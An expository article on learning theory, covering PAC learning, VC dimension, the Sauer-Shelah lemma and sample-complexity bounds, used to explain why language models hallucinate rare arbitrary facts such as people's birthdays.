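# The VC dimension, the number of examples learning requires, and why rare facts are hard to learn

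## Learning from examples, and what it means to learn a fact

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples and how many examples it needs. One of its central quantities is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a given set of yes/no functions can label in every possible way. It determines, up to constant factors, how many examples learning requires in the worst case. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced it in 1971. The theory partly explains why language models, the programs that produce text by predicting one word after another, produce plausible false statements, called hallucinations. The models are especially prone to hallucinating when very few texts contain the truth.

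*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 11 May 2025 of DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time. The researchers asked for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, as a day and month, and only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Three answers from one model are only an anecdote, but their disagreement suggests that the model had not stored a date for Kalai, since it would probably have repeated a stored date, even a wrong one. Newer models have made similar errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the same group asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" and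 received three different wrong expansions.

The birthday trial did not include Albert Einstein, but according to the 2025 paper, large models seldom get his birthday wrong. Nobody could work out 14 March from first principles any more easily than a date in autumn, so the difference must come from the models' training data, though explaining exactly how requires some theory.

### Learning from labelled examples

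Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the subject with papayas. Someone new to the fruit wants to predict, from its colour and softness, whether a papaya will taste good. Softness alone is enough for a small version of the problem. The input x is a papaya's softness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the label is yes if the fruit is tasty and no if it is not. An unknown true function f assigns every softness its correct label. The buyer assumes that f belongs to a certain function family, here the rules of the form "yes if the softness is at least t", with one rule for each t. (Other names for such a family are hypothesis class and concept class.)

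An example is an input together with its correct label. The inputs come independently at random from a fixed distribution D, here the mix of papayas on the market. A learner is a procedure that takes n examples and outputs a function h, its estimate of f. One sensible learner finds the least soft of the tasty papayas and sets the threshold at its softness. If no papaya was tasty, it outputs the function that always answers no.

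The error of h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution:

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x comes from D.

For the papaya learner, the error is the share of fruit whose softness lies between the true threshold and the learned one, because the two functions differ only on those papayas. The letter ε stands for the largest error the buyer will tolerate.

### Probably approximately correct

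The standard guarantee in learning theory goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A learner satisfies it for a function family if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number n such that n examples give

Pr[err(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

for every true function f in the family and every distribution D. The probability here is over the draw of the examples. In words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner outputs a function that mislabels at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs. The confidence parameter δ is thus the probability with which the learner may fail. The smallest n for which any learner can give this guarantee is the sample complexity of the family.

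The papaya learner meets the guarantee. Its error exceeds ε only if all n examples fall outside a range of softness, just above the true threshold, that has probability at least ε. One example falls outside that range with probability at most 1 − ε, so all n do with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Ninety papayas are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% probability, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01.

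The word "probably" is needed because a random sample may be unrepresentative. A buyer could draw 90 hard papayas in a row and learn almost nothing about tasty ones. "Approximately" is needed because some inputs are rare. Suppose one kind of input comes up once in a thousand draws and its label does not follow from the others. After 100 examples, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that the learner has not seen it and can only guess its label. In the lecture slides *PAC learning*, Shalev-Shwartz therefore tells students that they can hope only for an approximately correct function. Rare facts are hard to learn for much the same reason.

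The number 90 is the same for every market, whether the fruit is mostly soft, mostly hard or clustered around the threshold. It has to be, because the buyer does not know D and could not tell when to stop collecting examples if the number depended on it. The distribution of questions about people is also unknown, and it is very uneven, with a few famous names coming up constantly and millions of others hardly ever. A number that suffices for every distribution has to suffice for the worst one, so a learner may need far fewer examples on an easier distribution. The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes between training and use, as it would for a buyer who learned in one market and shopped in another.

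The idea of learning under any distribution goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which allows inputs to occur with arbitrary frequencies. Valiant is also usually credited with the PAC model, but this is slightly inaccurate. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out that the 1984 learner receives only positive examples, may ask an oracle for the label of any input, and must never answer yes when the correct answer is no. A PAC learner sees both labels, has no oracle and may err in either direction. Valiant also used a single parameter for both the error and the chance of failure, though he remarked that two would be more precise, and he mentioned allowing errors in both directions as an option. The papaya learner satisfies his stricter rule about errors because its threshold never falls below the true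 one. Hanneke and colleagues prove that some families are learnable in the PAC sense but not in Valiant's.

### When the true function is outside the family

So far the true function has belonged to the assumed family, which learning theorists call the realizable case. But the true function may be outside the family. Overripe papayas are soft and taste bad, so the real rule might be "yes if the softness lies between two values", which no single threshold can express. If a tenth of the market's fruit is overripe, even the best threshold may be wrong about a tenth of the time.

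Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, study learning with virtually no assumptions about the true function. The abstract of the 1992 conference version explains that the learning is called agnostic because the algorithm's designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. An agnostic learner is judged against the best function in its family, so if opt is the smallest error any function in the family achieves, the guarantee becomes err(h) ≤ opt + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition also covers noisy labels. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford treat the case in which each label is wrong with probability η. No function can then have an error below η against the noisy labels, and the true function's error is exactly η.

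Language models have errors of this kind too. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues take two sentences that end in "completely out of", one about a woman and one about a man. The previous two words are "out of" in both, so a trigram model cannot reliably continue one with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". On this pair opt is 1/2, and more training text does not lower it. A more recent example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. If the two had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues suppose, R1 succeeded because it is a better model, but a better model alone cannot supply a birthday that is missing from its training data.

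### Examples and computing time

A learner may have enough examples but not enough time. Valiant's definition requires an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. His 1984 paper uses cryptography to argue that this is a real restriction. Suppose a cipher encodes messages with a secret key, and no one can feasibly reconstruct the encoding function, even after seeing the encoded forms of many messages they chose. Then no fast algorithm can learn the family of encoding functions, one for each key. A learner with unlimited time could try every key and keep one that agrees with the examples.

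Sample complexity and the VC dimension both count examples and leave out computation time. Examples are the right thing to count for birthdays, because finding a date in a list takes almost no computation and the difficulty is that some dates are missing from the list.

### A fact as a labelled example

This framework represents a fact as a yes/no question. The input is a person paired with a date, and the label records whether the date is that person's birthday. "Is 14 March Einstein's birthday?" is labelled yes, and "Is 15 March Einstein's birthday?" is labelled no. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, defines the natural function family as all functions that answer yes to exactly one date for each person. Ignoring leap days, each person has one yes and 364 noes.

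Everyone has exactly one birthday, so the true function belongs to this family and the problem is realizable. It stays hard even if every label is correct. If all dates were equally likely, a learner that always answered no would be right 364 times in 365 without having learned anything. Kalai and colleagues therefore draw half of their inputs from true statements and half from false ones. Because error is the probability of a wrong answer on a randomly drawn question, a function can have a small error and still be wrong about thousands of obscure people, if hardly any questions concern them.

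Unlike many other things a model learns, birthdays follow no rule. Spelling has regularities, and a learner that has picked them up can judge words it has never seen. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, makes the same point with photographs of pets. From millions of pictures labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to tell the animals apart in new pictures. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would fail on new pictures however advanced it was, because nothing in a photograph indicates the date.

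Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts of the second sort arbitrary and contrast them with systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise uses "arbitrary" for facts a learner must observe and "systematic" for facts whose truth follows from underlying rules. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives phone numbers as another example of arbitrary facts. Many real facts fall in between (a surname is some evidence of nationality), so "arbitrary" is an idealization, though a very close one for birthdays. Arbitrary facts can also be well known. Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as Kalai's, and so are most capital cities, but models rarely get the capitals wrong because texts mention them so often.

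Valiant had already described the situation in 1984 with an urn of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals hardly anything about the rest. If there are only S types, a sample can include the types of nearly all the marbles, and the number of draws that Valiant proves sufficient grows roughly in proportion to S. With ten types, about 2,900 draws are enough for at least a 99% chance of seeing the types that make up all but 1% of the marbles. With a thousand types, about 201,000 are enough. Both figures hold however common or rare each type is.

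### How developers train a base model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, rather than to answer yes/no questions. In this stage, called pretraining, they fit the model to a very large collection of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and about 5.9 when p is 1/365. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the average penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss. The result is a base model, a language model trained only to match the distribution of its training text. It generates text by choosing one token after another according to its probabilities.

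Further training, called post-training, then turns the base model into an assistant, often using human ratings of its answers. One aim of post-training is to reduce hallucinations. The DeepSeek-V3 model in the birthday trial had been through both pretraining and post-training, so its wrong dates alone do not show what a base model would do.

Pretraining text has no true/false labels, as OpenAI notes. If the text is accurate, it consists only of positive examples. A base model is then closer to Valiant's original learner than to a PAC learner, except that it has no oracle to consult. Its training text repeats Einstein's birthday many times, may not contain Kalai's at all, and doesn't list the 364 dates that would be wrong.

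## Shattering and the VC dimension

The papaya buyer chooses among infinitely many thresholds, yet ninety examples are enough, so the number of functions in a family does not determine its sample complexity. Most thresholds differ only on papayas that nobody has sampled. Take three papayas with softness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 give the same labels to all three, and the whole family produces only four labellings: all no, yes for the softest alone, yes for the two softest, and all yes. Learning is possible because the family cannot produce the other four of the eight conceivable labellings. If the papaya at 0.5 is tasty, the one at 0.8 must be too, so the buyer need not try it.

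Suppose instead that the family contained a function for each of the eight labellings. Tasting two of the papayas would then reveal nothing about the third, because for either label of the third, some function in the family would match all three labels. A family *shatters* a set of m points if it contains a function for each of their 2ᵐ possible labellings. The *VC dimension* of the family, written d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the family shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

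A family has VC dimension at least d if it shatters one set of size d, even if it shatters no other set of that size. Its dimension is at most d if every set of size d + 1 has a labelling that the family cannot produce. Larger sets need no separate check because, as Sutherland (2023) points out in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, a family that shatters a set also shatters all its subsets. One shattered set is enough for the lower bound because the PAC guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including one that puts all its probability on that set.

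### Thresholds, intervals and half-planes

Thresholds on a line have dimension 1. For a single papaya, a threshold below its softness labels it yes and a threshold above its softness labels it no, so the family shatters one point. For two papayas, no threshold can label the harder one yes and the softer one no.

Intervals, the rules of the form "yes if the softness lies between a and b", suit a market with overripe fruit and have dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither. Given three, any interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one, so no interval produces the labelling yes, no, yes. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, extend the argument to rules that use up to s separate intervals, which have dimension 2s. With no limit on s, the dimension is infinite.

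If the buyer records colour as well as softness, each papaya is a point in a plane. A half-plane rule labels points yes on one side of a straight line and no on the other. This family has dimension 3. The three corners of a triangle show that the dimension is at least 3. If all three labels agree, a line that misses the triangle produces them. Otherwise one corner's label differs from the other two, and a line can separate that corner from the others. Either side of the line can be the yes side, so all eight labellings are possible.

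For the upper bound, we must show that half-planes cannot shatter any four points in the plane. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no half-plane can label that point no and the other three yes, because a half-plane that contains the corners of a triangle contains the whole triangle. This case includes four points on a single line, where the triangle is flattened. Otherwise, the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and no half-plane can label the ends of one diagonal yes and the ends of the other no. The yes side would have to contain all of the first diagonal and the no side all of the second, but the diagonals cross, and their crossing point cannot be on both sides.

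Half-planes cannot shatter three points on a line, because the labeling "yes, no, yes" is again impossible. Their dimension is still 3, because only one set of three points has to be shattered, and the triangle is such a set. Sutherland proves that, in general, linear rules on inputs with k measurements have dimension k + 1.

### Rectangles and finite families

Blumer and colleagues give the example of a man of medium build, defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. On a chart of weight against height, this definition is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Such rectangles have VC dimension 4 because they shatter four points arranged in a diamond but cannot shatter any five points. To show the latter, the lecture notes *The Combinatorial Core of Learning* (2026), from the course Topics in Learning Theory, pick out a leftmost, a rightmost,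 a highest and a lowest point from the five. Any rectangle that contains these also contains every remaining point.

Shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ different functions, so the VC dimension of a finite family is at most the base-2 logarithm of the family's size. A family of a thousand functions has dimension at most 9. It may be much lower; for example, a family of a thousand thresholds has dimension 1. The family of all 2ᴺ labellings of N points reaches the bound, with dimension N. In that family, the label of one point never limits the label of another, and the same is true of arbitrary facts such as different people's birthdays.

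### One parameter, infinite dimension

The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters for thresholds (one), intervals (two) and rectangles (four), but this doesn't hold for every family. The standard counterexample answers yes when sin(ωx) is positive and no otherwise. It has a single parameter, ω, but its VC dimension is infinite.

To label the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as no, yes and no, we can set ω = 1011π. Multiplying by the three points gives 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. The sine is negative just above an odd multiple of π and positive just above an even one, so the labels come out as no (101 is odd), yes (10 is even) and no (1 is odd). The number 1011 encodes the labels from right to left. Its final digit is always 1, and each digit before that is 1 for a no and 0 for a yes. Multiplying by a point moves the digit for that point's label into the units place. The same method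 works for any labeling of any number of points in the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so the VC dimension is infinite.

Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, write that this family shatters any finite set of distinct points on the axis. That is too strong, because no ω gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels yes, yes, no, yes. The first three labels force ω, up to whole turns of 2π, to be at least π/3 and less than π/2, and sin(4ω) is negative throughout that range, so the point 4 is labeled no. The VC dimension is still infinite, because that requires only one shattered set of each size.

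The trick needs a parameter of unlimited precision, since each additional label requires another digit. If a computer stored ω in 32 bits, the family would have at most 2³² functions and its VC dimension could not exceed 32. A family can also have more parameters than its VC dimension. The rule "yes if x is at least a + b + c" has three parameters but is still only a threshold. Corfield and colleagues cite support vector machines, a widely used type of classifier, as a practical example of a low VC dimension with many parameters. In neural networks, the VC dimension and the number of parameters are related but not equal.

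### How fast the number of labellings grows

The *growth function* of a family, Π(n), is the largest number of different labellings that the family produces on any n points. For thresholds it is n + 1, so thresholds can label ninety papayas in at most 91 of the 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) possible ways. For intervals it is 1 + n(n + 1)/2. For the family of all labellings it is 2ⁿ.

The VC dimension is the last n at which Π(n) equals 2ⁿ. Beyond it at least one labelling is missing from every set, but the definition alone does not reveal how many. A family might conceivably miss just a few and go on growing almost as fast as 2ⁿ. The Sauer-Shelah lemma excludes this. If the dimension is d, then for every n

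Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. For n ≥ d ≥ 1 this sum is at most (en/d)ᵈ, with e ≈ 2.718. Growth is thus exponential up to d and no faster than a polynomial of degree d afterwards.

With n = 20 and d = 3, the sum is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351. Twenty points have 1,048,576 possible labellings, so a family of dimension 3 can produce at most about one in 776 of them. The simpler formula gives a looser limit of about 5,950, which is still a small fraction of the total. Doubling n to 40 raises the limit only to 10,701, while the number of possible labellings passes a trillion. No limit below 1,351 holds for every family of dimension 3 on twenty points, because the family of all labellings with at most three yeses has dimension 3 and exactly 1,351 members. Half-planes also have dimension 3 but produce at most 382 labellings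 of twenty points.

The proof sets aside the last of the n points and looks at the labels of the first n − 1. Each pattern of labels on those points allows either one label or both on the last point. Let a be the number of patterns that allow one label and b the number that allow both. The total number of labellings is then a + 2b, or (a + b) + b. For the papayas at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, thresholds give the first two the patterns no-no, no-yes and yes-yes. Only no-no allows both labels on the third papaya, so a = 2, b = 1 and the total is 4.

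Now bound the two parts separately. The number a + b counts the labellings of n − 1 points by a family of dimension at most d. The b patterns that extend both ways cannot shatter any d of the first n − 1 points. If they did, those d points together with the last one would make a shattered set of size d + 1, which the family does not have. So these patterns form a family of dimension at most d − 1. Writing G(n, d) for the largest possible number of labellings of n points by a family of dimension at most d, this gives

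G(n, d) ≤ G(n − 1, d) + G(n − 1, d − 1).

Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, so the sums of binomial coefficients in the lemma satisfy it with equality. The lemma then follows by induction on n. The base cases are d = 0, where there is only one labelling, and n ≤ d, where there are at most 2ⁿ labellings.

The lemma's name is a little unfair. *About the origins of the VC lemma* (Bottou, 2011) traces the result to a 1968 announcement by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who published a proof in 1971. Their bound had one term too many, so for n = 20 and d = 3 it guarantees only a count below 6,196. Norbert Sauer proved the exact bound in 1972, after the mathematician Paul Erdős passed the question to him. Saharon Shelah usually shares the credit for work published the same year, though Bottou could not find the lemma in Shelah's papers.

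### The question behind the 1971 paper

Vapnik and Chervonenkis began working on pattern recognition in Moscow in the early 1960s. They faced the problem of explaining why we should expect a rule that makes no errors on the training examples to make few on new ones (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015, *Measures of Complexity*).

Their first attempts dealt with a finite list of N rules, one of which a teacher was using to label objects. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015), written in 2004, describes their hope that about log N well-chosen examples would identify the teacher's rule. This fails in a simple case. Suppose there are N − 1 objects, and N − 1 of the rules each answer yes to a different object and no to the rest, while the last rule answers no to every object. If the teacher uses the last rule, each example eliminates only one other rule, so the learner has to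 see every object. In 1963 they switched to random examples and accepted any rule that was nearly right, and the number of examples needed then grew only with log N. In modern terms this family has VC dimension 1, since no rule answers yes to two objects, so it is easy to learn approximately even though identifying the exact rule can require every object.

Critics objected that the result covered only finitely many rules, when even a straight line has infinitely many positions. Others thought the infinite case was easy. Chervonenkis recalls arguing in the summer of 1965 with Yakov Khurgin and a student, Loginov, who held that about 300 observations would bring a learner within 10% of the best possible rule, with no restrictions on the rules. They reasoned that 300 observations give a good estimate of the error of any fixed rule, and therefore of every rule. Chervonenkis replied that a random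 Muscovite was very unlikely to have syphilis, but a Muscovite at a venereal clinic was much more likely to have it. Similarly, the estimate is unlikely to be far off for a rule fixed in advance, but much more likely to be far off for a rule chosen because it did best on the observations.

The objection is sound, because a learner picks its function for doing well on the examples. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, there is about a 62% chance that somebody gets all ten right, and that person has no better chance than anyone else on the next ten. But ten correct guesses by one person chosen in advance would be strong evidence of something unusual.

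Bernoulli's theorem guarantees that the frequency of a single event approaches its probability as trials accumulate. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when this holds for a whole class of events at once, so that even the largest gap between frequency and probability shrinks to zero. In learning, each function h defines one event, "h mislabels the input". The event's frequency is the share of examples that h mislabels, and its probability is err(h). If all the gaps are small, the function that does best on the examples has a true error close to its error on the examples, however the learner chose it.

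The growth function came out of this work in the summer of 1966. Chervonenkis had realized that a second random sample could stand in for the whole population. The two samples contain only finitely many points, which even an infinite family can label in only finitely many ways, so the old argument for finite lists applies again. The resulting bound multiplies the growth function by a factor that shrinks exponentially with n. If the growth function is polynomial, the bound goes to zero, which guarantees uniform convergence under every distribution. By the lemma, this holds for every family of finite dimension. For thresholds, the theorem says that the proportion of sampled papayas softer than t approaches the true proportion for all t at once. Statisticians already knew this special case as Glivenko's theorem, though Chervonenkis says that he and Vapnik came across it only while preparing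 their paper.

### Popper and falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if observations could refute it. On a shattered set, no observation can refute the claim that the true function belongs to the family, because whatever the labels are, some function in the family fits them. Corfield and colleagues give the example of the claim that a plane can separate women from men in a chart of weight, height and waist size. Planes in three dimensions have VC dimension 4, so four people whose measurements do not all lie in one plane cannot refute the claim, whatever their sexes. With any five people, some combinations of sexes would refute it.

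Popper proposed a similar number in 1934. A theory has Popper's dimension d if no d observations can refute it but some d + 1 can. His number is thus one less than the size of the *smallest* set that the family fails to shatter, whereas the VC dimension is the size of the *largest* set that it does shatter. For half-planes, the VC dimension is 3 but Popper's number is 2, because three points on a line labeled yes, no, yes refute the theory. For the sine family on the positive numbers, the VC dimension is infinite but Popper's number is at most 3, because the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 can refute the theory.

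Popper applied his own definition inconsistently. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of 5, although three positions in a straight line would refute it. He also treated the number of free parameters as a guide to falsifiability and counted sine curves as simple. Corfield and colleagues find these mistakes hard to excuse, but they offer a more charitable reading, that Popper was interested in a different kind of learning, in which the scientist looks for examples that could refute a theory. Suppose the scientist has found a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, and a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist. The scientist then searches for a woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist, whose point would lie on the same line and refute the theory. A learner that takes examples as they come would almost never meet three people whose measurements line up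 so exactly.

This reading also explains why widening the domain affects the two notions in opposite ways. For Popper, a theory about all heavenly bodies is easier to refute than one about planets alone, because there are more places to look for a counterexample. Adding inputs to a function family's domain can raise its VC dimension but never lower it, since it creates more sets that the family might shatter. *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension* (2013) therefore looks for closer counterparts to Popper's notion in learning with membership queries, where the learner picks an input and asks for its label, as Valiant's learner could.

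Popper also denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable. Corfield and colleagues object that this leaves no way to say how much to trust the predictions of a well-tested theory, though everybody relies on astronomers for the date of the next eclipse. They suggest that learning theory could have filled this gap, because for families of finite VC dimension it gives a PAC guarantee about the accuracy of predictions without assigning a probability to the theory itself.

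## How many examples are enough

The figure of 90 papayas depended on all the learner's mistakes falling in one range just above the true threshold. Most families lack this structure, but a cruder argument works for any finite family and every learner that outputs a *consistent* function, meaning a member of the family that agrees with all the examples.

### Finite families

Call a function bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad function labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all n examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If the family H contains |H| functions, at most |H| of them are bad. The chance that at least one bad function survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, |H|e^(−εn). This sum is at most δ when

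n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With a thousand functions, an ε of 5% and a δ of 1%, 231 examples are enough. A million functions raise the number only to 369. Any rule with a single 32-bit parameter, including the sine rule, needs at most 536. Because the sum covers every bad function at once, the bound holds even if the learner chooses a function after seeing the examples. This answers Chervonenkis's objection of 1965.

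For an infinite family the sum is infinite, however small each term is. Most of the terms are redundant, since if no sampled papaya lies between two thresholds, either both are consistent with the sample or neither is. Counting labellings of the n examples instead of functions does not work directly, because all consistent functions give the examples the same correct labels, and the bad ones differ from the good ones only on inputs outside the sample.

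### The double-sample argument

In their proof, Vapnik and Chervonenkis use a second sample as a finite set of other inputs on which the errors of bad functions can appear. Blumer and colleagues give a simpler version of the proof for the realizable case. They suppose that, after the n training examples, n more are drawn from the same distribution. The learner never sees these extra examples, which are used only to bound its chance of failure.

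Let A be the event that some bad function agrees with all the training examples. Let B be the event that some function agrees with all the training examples but mislabels at least εn/2 of the fresh ones. When A happens, any one of the bad functions that agree with the training examples mislabels more than εn of the fresh examples on average. If n is at least 2/ε, it mislabels at least εn/2 of them with probability above 1/2. So B happens in more than half the cases in which A does, and Pr[A] is at most 2 Pr[B]. It is now enough to bound Pr[B], and B involves only 2n inputs.

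Next, we fix the 2n examples, shuffle them, and split them in half to form the two samples. This doesn't change the probability of B, because the examples come independently from one distribution, so every order is equally likely. Suppose a function mislabels k of the 2n examples, where k is at least εn/2. For this function to cause B, all k must land in the fresh half. The first lands there with probability 1/2, and each later one with a slightly lower probability, given that the earlier ones have already taken places there. The probability that all k land there is therefore at most 2^(−k), which is below one in a million when k is 20. Since k is at least εn/2, this probability is at most 2^(−εn/2).

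Finally, count the functions. Those that label the 2n inputs identically make identical errors on them, so they need counting only once, which leaves at most Π(2n) to count, where Π is the growth function. Adding up the chances gives

Pr[A] ≤ 2 · Π(2n) · 2^(−εn/2).

If the dimension d is finite, the Sauer-Shelah lemma limits Π(2n) to (2en/d)ᵈ once 2n is at least d. The bound then goes to zero as n grows, so a finite dimension suffices for learning. If the dimension is infinite, Π(2n) is 2^(2n), which grows faster than the other factor shrinks, and the bound is useless. For thresholds, Π(2n) is 2n + 1, and the inequality guarantees an error of at most 5% with 99% probability after 726 papayas. That is about eight times the 90 from the direct argument, because this proof uses nothing about thresholds except how many labellings they produce.

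Blumer and colleagues also require the family to be "well-behaved", so that the events in the proof have probabilities, and they describe a family for which the theorem fails without this condition. Under the continuum hypothesis, an assumption from set theory, the numbers from 0 to 1 can be ordered so that each has only countably many before it. Let each function answer yes from some point in this order onwards. The dimension is 1, as for ordinary thresholds. If the true answer is always no, a learner can choose the function that starts answering yes just after the last sampled number in this order, which agrees with every example. That function answers yes to all but countably many numbers, so under the uniform distribution its error is 1 however many examples the learner has. Half-planes, rectangles and the other families used in practice are all well-behaved.

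### The 1989 bound

Solving the inequality for n, Blumer and colleagues show that every consistent function has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if n is at least

max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

The 1989 bound can be lower than the finite-family bound even when the family is finite. For example, there are at least 2^499,500 different linear rules on a thousand yes/no measurements, so for an ε of 5% the finite-family bound is at least 6.9 million examples. The VC dimension of these rules is at most 1,001, and the 1989 bound is about 1.3 million examples.

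For a family of dimension 1,000,000 and an ε of 1%, the formula gives 8 × 10⁸ × log₂(1,300), or about 8.3 billion examples. The value of δ hardly matters here, because the term containing it is the larger one only when δ is below about 2 to the power of minus 20 million.

The number of examples actually needed is far smaller. Part of the excess comes from simplifying the bound to get a neat formula for n. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) gives the bound before it is solved for n, as an error of at most 2(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ))/n, and solving this numerically gives about 2.8 billion examples. The bound also adds up the chances of all the labellings, which overcounts because functions with nearly the same errors tend to fit the same samples. The rest of the excess arises because the guarantee has to cover the worst consistent function in the worst family of that dimension.

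Learners designed for a particular family can need far fewer examples than the general formula gives. For the rectangles that describe a medium build, Blumer and colleagues analyse a learner that draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. Its errors all lie in four strips along the inside edges of the true rectangle. If each strip that has probability ε/4 contains an example, the total error is below ε, and (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough for that. With ε at 5% and δ at 1%, that is 480 examples, against 5,135 from the general formula. Another example is the family of all labellings of a million points, whose dimension is also a million. If a learner remembers the labels it has seen, each point contributes at most 1/(en) to its expected error after n examples, under any distribution, so about 37 million examples are enough to bring that error down to 1%.

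### Why a consistent function can be a poor choice

The factor log₂(13/ε) grows as the tolerated error shrinks, and for decades nobody knew whether learning required it. A learner that outputs an arbitrary consistent function sometimes does require it. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) explains why, with an argument that also applies to papayas.

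Suppose there are 51 varieties and exactly one is tasty. The family has 51 functions, each returning yes for a single variety, and its dimension is 1. The market does not stock the tasty variety, but the buyer does not know this. Each of the other 50 makes up 2% of the fruit, so a buyer who guesses that one of those 50 is the tasty one has an error of 2%. To get below 1%, the buyer must name the missing variety, and can be sure which one it is only after tasting all the others. Collecting all 50 takes 225 papayas on average, because near the end most purchases are of varieties already tasted. With m varieties on sale, the average is about m ln m, and the extra logarithm comes from the ln m.

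A buyer who is allowed to answer "none of them is tasty" can avoid all errors in this market without tasting anything. That function is outside the family, because every function in the family labels one variety tasty, but the PAC guarantee doesn't require the learned function to belong to the family. Bousquet and colleagues show that for every d there is a family of VC dimension d in which every learner that must choose a function from the family needs the logarithm.

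Other families do not need the extra logarithm. Support vector machines learn half-planes by choosing the separating line that leaves the widest gap between the yeses and the noes. At most three examples in the plane determine this line, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Bousquet and colleagues use this stability to derive a bound without the extra logarithm, which settles a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis posed in 1974. With ε at 5% and δ at 1%, their bound gives 357 examples for half-planes, compared with 3,851 from the 1989 formula. For linear rules of dimension 1,000,000 and an ε of 1%, their bound gives about 279 million.

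### Optimal learners

A learner for every family of rules must be able to choose a rule outside the family, and the simplest way to do this is by majority vote. Suppose each rule in the family calls exactly one variety tasty. If three buyers each name a different variety, the majority answers no for every variety, which no rule in the family does.

Voting works because two functions trained on different examples seldom make the same mistakes. Suppose g has an error of 2%, and h is trained to label correctly 100,000 examples that weren't used to train g. About 2,000 of these fall where g is wrong, so h has in effect been trained on 2,000 examples from that region and will rarely be wrong there unless the dimension is large. Hans Simon used this idea in 2015 to reduce the logarithm to a very slowly growing function.

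*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed it entirely. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) gives a simplified description of Hanneke's algorithm, which divides the sample into quarters and makes three recursive calls. Each call subdivides the first quarter further and receives a different pair of the other three quarters. Each call therefore lacks one quarter that the other two calls have in full, and this quarter serves the same purpose as the 100,000 examples above. The algorithm trains one consistent function on each resulting subsample and takes a majority vote. The subsamples overlap heavily, so each function is still trained on most of the data.

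The drawback is that the algorithm makes many subsamples, 59,049 (3¹⁰) from 1,048,576 examples (4¹⁰). Larsen proved that bagging, a standard method that Leo Breiman published in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging draws each subsample at random from the data, with repetition allowed. For the same number of examples and a δ of 1%, 345 subsamples are enough.

*Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) proves that a majority vote of three functions is enough to achieve an average error of order d/n, which is the best possible. The method splits the data into three equal parts and trains a consistent function on each. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the functions are wrong, so the proof bounds how often two of them err together.

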